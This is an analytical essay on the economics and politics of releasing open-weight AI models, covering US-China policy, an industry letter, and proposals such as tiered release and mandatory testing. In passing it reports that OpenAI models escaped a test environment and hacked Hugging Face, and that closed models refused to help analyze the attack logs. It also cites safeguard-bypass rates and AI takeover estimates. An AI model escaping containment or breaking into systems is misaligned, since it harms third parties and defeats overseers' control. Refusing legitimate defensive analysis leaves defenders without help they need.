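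This is a correlation, and differences between developers could explain much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have built many of the leading models, and their business is selling access. The regression does not test whether an individual company starts publishing when its lead shrinks, which is what the loop requires. Habibi also had scores for only some models, and better models are probably more likely to have them.

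### Licensing income or outside help

To explain the pattern, Habibi built a mathematical model of a technology firm that owns a language model at least as good as the best open one. The firm also owns some of the software products that could use its language model. In each period, the firm can either sell access to the language model or publish it permanently.

If the firm sells access, it earns fees from other companies, but only its own use improves the model. If it publishes, it loses the fees, but everyone's use improves the model, and its own products become more profitable. The model's quality in the next period is

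closed: *q* + *ψK*
open: *q* + *ψK* + *φL*

where *q* is its quality now, *K* is the computing power the firm itself spends on using the model, and *L* is what everybody else spends. *ψ* and *φ* measure how efficiently each kind of use turns into improvement.

The fees depend on the best open alternative. With Habibi's baseline settings, the most that a customer would pay for access is proportional to

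*q*^0.82 − *r*^0.82

where *r* is the quality of the open alternative. Suppose the closed model has a quality of 120. If the open one improves from 100 to 110, the most that any customer would pay falls by half. If it reaches 120, nobody will pay anything.

The firm keeps its model closed if its lead over the best open model is above a threshold and publishes if the lead is below it. The threshold is a roughly constant percentage of the open model's quality. If it were 10 percent, a firm with a model at 120 would keep it closed while the best open model was at 100, because its lead would be 20 percent. It would publish once the open model reached 110 and the lead fell to about 9 percent. Someone else's release can therefore cause the firm to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. This can happen even if the firm doesn't believe the futility claim, so the result supports the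 self-reinforcing thesis.

Mid-sized firms have the most reason to publish their models. A small firm has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to charge for access. A very large firm that owns most of the relevant products makes nearly all of the improvements itself, so it gains little from outsiders. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the products that could use language models, which would explain why they publish more than startups do.

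Habibi's weakest assumption is that using an open model automatically makes it better. Cursor used a great deal of computing power to improve Kimi K2.5 but kept the resulting weights in its own product. Developers also tend to build derivatives from the original model instead of someone else's improved version. If outside use contributes little enough, the firm in Habibi's analysis never publishes its model, even when its lead is tiny. Real releases would then need another commercial explanation, such as Nvidia's interest in selling more chips to people who run open models.

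### When a good open model discourages new ones

A strong open release can also reduce the number of developers who build new models to publish. In Habibi's model, developing a new language model costs more as the best open one improves, and the new model may turn out anywhere from no better than the existing one to five times as good. While open models are poor, both small and large firms find development worthwhile. Once open models are good, only large firms do, and small firms use the free models instead. Fewer developers would then be left to keep the loop going.

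This result depends on the assumed cost. Published designs and training data from other models can make development cheaper, as they did for Thinking Machines' Inkling, but Habibi's cost formula omits these savings. New companies have also kept entering the market. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the US startup Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in October 2026. But Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection, so Beam is weak evidence of what startups without such a backer will do.

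Conversely, a developer that pulls far enough ahead of every open model has a reason to stop publishing, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. A closed firm may also try to hold back its open competitors. Habibi finds that such a firm should charge less than the price that would earn it the most today, because customers who switch to the open model will help improve that model.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without including any rival. It describes one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the general model is weak, its owner opens it partway so that the second company can afford to improve it. If it is strong, the owner closes it because it earns enough without outside help. The paper compares this with Google, which publishes smaller models and sells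 access to its best ones. In this account, the owner closes a model because of the model's own strength, while in Habibi's data only the lead seemed to matter.

Some Chinese developers appear to be starting to charge more for their successful models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such changes would fit Habibi's threshold, although Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

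### After DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 caused a panic in US markets. Within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years. He also wrote that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In March OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight model, and in August released the two gpt-oss models.

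OpenAI released gpt-oss after R1, as one would expect if companies lose less by publishing when their lead is smaller. OpenAI said customers wanted models they could run themselves, which is consistent with this explanation because R1 had given those customers an alternative. R1 may have changed what OpenAI was willing to publish below the frontier, but OpenAI gave up fairly little. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed.

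American politicians disagreed about how to respond. In April 2025, the House select committee on China proposed restricting exports of AI models to China and barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. CyberScoop reported that the committee wanted the government to tighten export controls but also to prepare for them to fail.

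*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) describes several plans that administration officials drafted to keep Chinese models out of the US. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of them.

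The administration instead endorsed open weights. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for leading American open models because they could become global standards in business and research, but it left each developer to decide whether to release its models. This argument is about influence and doesn't depend on withholding being futile. It still makes one country's releases a reason for another's, because if companies around the world are going to build on a free model, the US government would like it to be American.

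### After Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of building web pages and app screens. It also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers while costing roughly 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

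The next day David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, used K3 to argue against a proposal for federal agencies to approve new models before release. If Americans "bog ourselves down", he wrote, "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". His argument that regulation is futile is partly right, because US regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. But K3 was weaker evidence for it than the coding results suggested. British and American government testers found K3's hacking skills well below the frontier, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations put the gap at about six months. Delaying the spread of hacking tools by six months could still be worthwhile.

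Other officials drew the opposite conclusion from K3 and revived the 2025 plans. They considered sanctions, the trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese open-weight developers, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the two companies would lock in their position and organized against them.

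In the week of July 20, administration officials defended open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable through large-scale, covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounted to theft. TechRadar reports that Moonshot denied distilling Fable. By objecting to the alleged distillation rather than to the release of the weights, the government could punish particular Chinese companies without opposing open weights in general.

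### The open letter

On July 24, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter against restricting open weights (Fortune, 2026). The first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed some of the letter's safety claims but opposed a ban, Axios reported. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories.

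A reader can identify the futility claims in the letter by asking whether each of its arguments would still hold if nobody else were going to publish a comparable model.

| Argument | The signatories' reasoning | If nobody else were going to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Startups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices | Stronger, since they would have no other open model to use |
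| Competition | More companies can compete in models, chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices | Stronger |
| Customer control | Organizations can protect their data, adapt models and avoid depending on one supplier | Stronger |
| Outside scrutiny | Many researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards, and fewer systems depend on a few closed models | About the same |
| Defense | Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models | Weaker, since fewer attackers would have such models |
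| Innovation abroad | Premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas | Much weaker |

The first four arguments don't depend on the futility claim, and those about access, competition and customer control are even in tension with it. Now that anyone can download K3, a startup that wants a cheap model to build on gains less from a second one of the same quality. Each release therefore makes the futility claim more plausible and the access argument for the next similar release less pressing, so a developer can't use both at full strength for the same model.

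The defense argument relies partly on attackers already having powerful AI, but some of the evidence for it does not depend on other companies' releases. In July 2026, closed OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models that it could run itself. Closed developers could meet the same need by giving trusted defenders versions that refuse less, but Hugging Face could not wait for permission.

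The warning about innovation moving overseas combines two claims. The first is that restrictions would be futile because people elsewhere would develop and publish the same capability. The second is that the US would lose companies, researchers and influence, which could be serious even if the restrictions did delay the capability. Microsoft and the other signatories offered no evidence in the letter for either claim. K3 shows that a Chinese company can build a strong open-weight model, but not that American restrictions would cause more such models to appear there.

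The warning also applies better to a rule against publishing American weights, which might lead researchers to move abroad, than to the measures officials were considering in July. Those measures were aimed at Chinese models, whose developers are already abroad. Their main risk is that American companies such as Cursor and Harvey would lose cheap models to build on, while their foreign competitors could still use them.

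The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and supported targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models. They objected to *premature* restrictions but did not describe a capability that would make a restriction timely, so it is hard to know when they would accept one.

Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that open models create more customers for Nvidia's chips and lower costs for companies such as Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models. These financial interests make the number of signatures weak evidence for the signatories' arguments, though the arguments may still be right.

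OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. In Habibi's model, a firm with a small lead gains from a stronger open ecosystem, while a firm with a large lead gains from a weaker one and might lobby for regulation. OpenAI's reported push against its Chinese rivals fits the second case, but signing the letter does not. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried more about the government deciding which models companies could offer. Signing also required little of the company, since the letter committed nobody to publishing anything.

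### US policy since the letter

After the industry protested, the administration dropped the harsher options for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. In August it completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The White House did not plan to publish the document.

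This left closed models more tightly supervised than open ones. In June, the Commerce Department had required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Such rules give developers another reason to publish their models. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a company pays a regulatory cost unless its AI model is open enough to be exempt. An order that takes a product off the market raises that cost much more than a voluntary review, which adds little.

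Congress has concentrated on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using them or buying software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would ban models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, at the Department of Defense. Zhou reports that this ban would also cover derivatives of the banned models and models that others had distilled from them. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but neither was law.

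These bills could discourage American companies that want government customers from building on Kimi or Qwen releases. Those companies might switch to American open-weight models, though, in which case the bills would change whose releases they build on without reducing how much they build.

In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei network equipment that American carriers installed and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The committee complained that the US had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is about building one. So even some of the strongest critics of Chinese open weights want an American competitor.

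The committee also rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. Its example was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers had compared with a model from five months earlier. Five months is close to six, and a lag of either length gives little protection if nobody uses the time. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but that had not stopped it from publishing.

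Each popular release also creates users who would lose something if the government restricted it. The committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and it questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer about their choice of models. On December 2, 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Companies that have built products on open weights will resist restrictions whether or not they believe the futility claim. A restriction is therefore harder to pass after several years of releases than before the first one, even if the models have become more dangerous.

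## What could interrupt the loop, and whether it should be interrupted

Developers or governments could try to interrupt the loop at any step. Every attempt is hardest when one company is committed to releasing its models regardless of what others do, because that company can supply the next starting point by itself.

### Restraint that depends on others

The easiest way to interrupt the loop, which requires no law, is for a developer to promise to withhold a model for as long as its rivals withhold theirs. This acts on the first link, where expectation leads to release. If universal release and universal restraint are both stable, credible promises can move developers from release to restraint.

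A promise among companies to withhold model weights is easier to check than most promises about AI, since anyone can see when a company publishes them. It is harder to enforce, because the natural penalty for breaking it is that the other companies publish too, which they can never reverse.

Whether the promise can survive a developer that always publishes depends on its wording. Suppose three leading developers face a fourth that publishes every model and trails them by six months. If the three promise to hold back only while *everyone* does, the promise is void from the first day. If each promises to withhold a model until somebody else has published its equal, the public gets each new capability six months later than it otherwise would, and the promise applies again to the next model. Williams and colleagues warn of the danger in the first wording, that a single "defector" from safety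 norms could cause standards to fall rapidly across the industry.

### Shared limits on what to publish

Developers could instead agree not to release models with certain capabilities. This would break the fourth link if the limit applied regardless of what rivals had published, because a shorter lag would no longer make the next model easier to approve.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, looks a lot like a committed releaser, but it co-wrote a detailed proposal for limiting some releases with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three zones. Developers publish a model in the green zone, where even a maliciously modified version would pose an acceptable risk. They restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. The threshold for danger is lower than for closed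 models because a skilled team can remove an open model's safeguards and repost it for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

Two developers could still put the same model in different zones, because the framework relies on a "holistic judgment" that includes how much harm society could absorb at the time. The framework also treats models well below the closed frontier more leniently, so the baseline again moves as that frontier advances.

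*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of what happens without a common standard. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological and other weapons. The same month DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no shared test existed that could have determined whether it was.

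Other developers can keep obeying a limit even if one is committed to releasing its models regardless. But the limit then delays the spread of capabilities only by the months that developer trails the others, and they may lose users while they wait. It isn't clear that any large developer is fully committed to open release, though. In July 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that China might soon change its rules on open weights, as models like Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closed in on the frontier.

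### Delayed and tiered release

The following month, Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the company presented the model on August 14 but withheld the weights because it had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Vetted security partners tested it first. Z.ai missed its announced release date and published the weights on August 28. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia works with Z.ai, so the researcher isn't an independent source.

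It was also short. Commey collected the dates in the table below, except those for GLM-5.3.

| Model | Days from announcement to published weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full model) | 264 |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 |

Z.ai had wanted the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but it doesn't seem to have helped much. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, simple techniques got around the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

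Delaying the release of weights affects the second and third links, since others can't start from weights they don't have. Its effect depends on how strong those links are. Suppose every developer holds its weights back for three months. If followers train their models from scratch, each capability becomes public three months late, and the delay never grows. If they can't begin a new model until they have the weights of the last one, the delays add up, and the fourth generation arrives a year late. The first case is probably closer to reality, because most of the strongest open-weight developers pretrain their own models.

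Tiered release gives different people different kinds of access. For models above a danger threshold, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, after checks like those UK Biobank uses to control access to its large store of medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model without downloading the weights. But a single careless or dishonest recipient can defeat restricted downloads by leaking the weights, as happened with the first LLaMA.

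A committed releaser puts an end date on any delay or tier. Until then, both can still work.

### Testing every capable model

Mandatory testing could stop even a developer committed to releasing its models openly, if the law applied to that developer. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants the tests to establish whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

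Such a law would act on the first link. A developer could still expect its rivals to publish, but could not respond by publishing a model that had failed.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China's government would have to agree. He thinks this may be possible, because preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is in China's interest too. So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to much less than letting a test block a Chinese company's best model. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

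The US doesn't require such tests at home either. Even its voluntary framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report. Several proposals would go further:

- OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.
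- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4, would require independent testing and ban the most dangerous systems.

If the US alone required tests, an American open-weight model that failed would stay private while an equivalent Chinese model was still released, and the loop would continue through Chinese releases. Barring American companies from using those models would do little for safety because, as Amodei points out, the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

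Even a global test needs a pass mark. If examiners passed every model that added little to the risk from those already public, the test would repeat the fourth link of the loop. If they took account of how easily people can remove safeguards, the test would be harder for open-weight models to pass than for Anthropic's closed ones, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in whether they do.

Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China, which don't need the committed releaser's consent. With fewer chips, that developer should fall further behind, so everyone else's restraint would delay the spread of capabilities for longer. But Commey notes that chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

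### What a few months can buy

Even if a capability is certain to spread, delaying its release can permanently prevent some of the harm, as long as defenses arrive on a date that doesn't depend on the release. If a defense will be ready in 24 months, publishing today exposes people for 24 months, and publishing in six months exposes them for 18. But if defenders start work only once attacks begin, a later release just postpones the same 24 months of exposure.

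The six-month warning period that Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten counts on would help in the first situation. The best example of such a head start so far is the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues say let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

But defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and a set date can arrive without much progress. Commey therefore recommends tying a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and the amount of important software they cover. In the example where slow defenders had an 11 percent chance of success with a year's head start, even an unlimited one would leave their chance at about 11 percent.

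Six months could be enough for a bank to test and install updates. It would probably be too short for a hospital whose old equipment no longer gets updates, and for developing defenses against most biological threats. Amodei worries that a capable model could help people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He compares that defense to Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

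Some biological defenses may be quicker to put in place than a vaccine. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, thinks better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that can help amateurs make biological weapons, though not from models that can help with advanced weapons research. A delay long enough to set up that screening could matter a good deal, even if vaccines took years longer.

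Alexander's view of politics is less encouraging. He says the public hates preparing for a threat but loves reacting after it has struck. If he is right, only defenders who already took the threat seriously would make much use of a six-month lead.

### "Someone else will do it"

The futility claim can also serve as a moral excuse, on the grounds that a developer does nothing wrong by contributing to a harm that will happen anyway.

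Critics object that this makes a collectively unacceptable outcome look normal. If a laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic, they argue, a second laboratory with equally bad security doesn't make the first one acceptable. They also doubt that dividing the risk among developers helps. With three to ten leading AI developers, each one's share is very roughly a third to a tenth of the total, and a tenth of a serious chance of human extinction is still far too much. This estimate doesn't hold if any one developer would probably cause the disaster alone, but that hardly makes their conduct better.

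The laboratory comparison is not entirely clear-cut. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity do occasionally treat the added risk as fairly low when several laboratories already work with a virus. But those laboratories operate under much stricter oversight than AI developers do.

Williams and colleagues instead compare AI companies to the owners of five asbestos mines where the same worker spends a career. None of the mines provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that its precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. An AI company might be especially likely to be held liable if it had recognized a risk, adopted safeguards and then weakened them because a rival had none, since it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

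We can also test the excuse in the mine example by asking what would happen if everyone who relied on it stopped doing so. If four of the five companies had provided protection, the worker would have had only one dangerous exposure and would not have become ill. The excuse is therefore true of each of those four companies separately but not of all four together, however careless the fifth is.

AI releases differ in that one published model is enough to make a capability public. If one developer is committed to publishing an equivalent model soon, the excuse can hold for all the others as a group. But it fails for the group when each developer merely expects the others to publish, because the capability would stay private if they all held back.

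The best defense of the excuse looks only at consequences. If an equivalent model is already public and just as easy to use, keeping a second one private may protect nobody, and the developer gives up real benefits for the sake of clean hands. Commey works out a version of this for a hostile state that already has a substitute. Releasing the model is then better if

*B* − *M* > *ρ* × *I*

where *B* is the yearly benefit to defenders and other users, *M* the yearly cost of extra casual misuse, *I* the one-time loss from being unable to recall the model, and *ρ* the discount rate. Take Commey's rate of 0.35 and, for illustration, a one-time loss of 10 and a benefit of 8. The right-hand side is 3.5. If casual misuse costs 4, the left-hand side is also 4 and release is better. If it costs 5, withholding is better. So "the Chinese government already has it" can be true and still not justify a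 release, because casual misusers don't have it.

### The case for leaving the loop alone

Some people who take these dangers seriously still think fighting open releases is a mistake. Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where such models stayed closed and well protected. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Yet Greenblatt thinks the releases would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would see sooner what AI can do.

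The argument depends on how large the later danger is. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people, from takeover and other causes. 100,000 deaths are one part in 16,000 of that, so a year of open releases would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it reduced the larger danger by that fraction. If it increased the larger danger by the same fraction, the expected deaths from the releases would double to 200,000. The argument therefore depends on whether releases reduce or increase the larger danger, and nobody can measure an effect that small.

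One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that they had seen little evidence of safety researchers using the full-size DeepSeek models rather than much smaller ones. If researchers mostly use the smaller models, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing those and withholding the largest. Another commenter pointed out that North Korea probably can't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one for dangerous purposes.

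Greenblatt's view reverses for more capable models. Greenblatt thinks open weights will probably be harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The same is probably true of models that greatly accelerate biological weapons research. Greenblatt was writing in 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so the case for open weights may apply to fewer upcoming releases than it did then.

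Greenblatt thinks that fighting early releases to set a precedent for later, more dangerous ones would achieve too little for the effort. Campaigners would be fighting hard for a demand they didn't much believe in, and large companies and governments probably won't want to publish the most dangerous models anyway. This last point depends on the loop stopping by itself in time. If habit, competition and a moving baseline lead developers to release dangerous models, an early precedent would be much more useful. Greenblatt does support pressing companies to keep the safety limits they have already set, which is an easier way to weaken the fourth link.

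Alexander also advises against campaigning for a ban on open weights now, because he expects clear warnings before a catastrophe. AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. For example, criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, or an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He thinks governments would then panic and ban open weights, and that campaigning earlier would use up goodwill and fail.

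He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that perhaps nobody would attempt an attack in the interval between the two levels. Another problem is that a ban would stop the next release but would not recall the models already in circulation. Waiting for a warning is therefore safe only if the world can tolerate the harm that models published by then could cause.

The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that powerful open models should be permitted by default, and restricted only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply, for instance by fixing software or controlling dangerous materials. It warns that otherwise everyone would have to rent their most important tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". The commentary assumed in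 August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That became harder to believe after GLM-5.3 showed that it could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

The same commentary concedes that open alternatives "aren't inevitable", because frontier models cost so much to build that few companies can afford to give them away. This is nearly the opposite of the futility claim. If open frontier models might disappear without support, then withholding them can work, and the question is whether doing so is desirable.

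Other opponents of restriction would rather change who supplies open models. Hedlin's (2026) *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* calls for the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. Both proposals are based on the assumptions that people will keep building on open models and that Chinese developers will dominate the field unless Americans compete. A safer American model could protect ordinary users from accidents, but it would do less to prevent deliberate misuse because criminals could still download less safe models.

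The two sides are closer on testing than they appear in public debate. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for outside evaluations before release, with the findings shared with government testers. But it would let the developer make and document the release decision, while the Senate draft would let the government overrule that decision.
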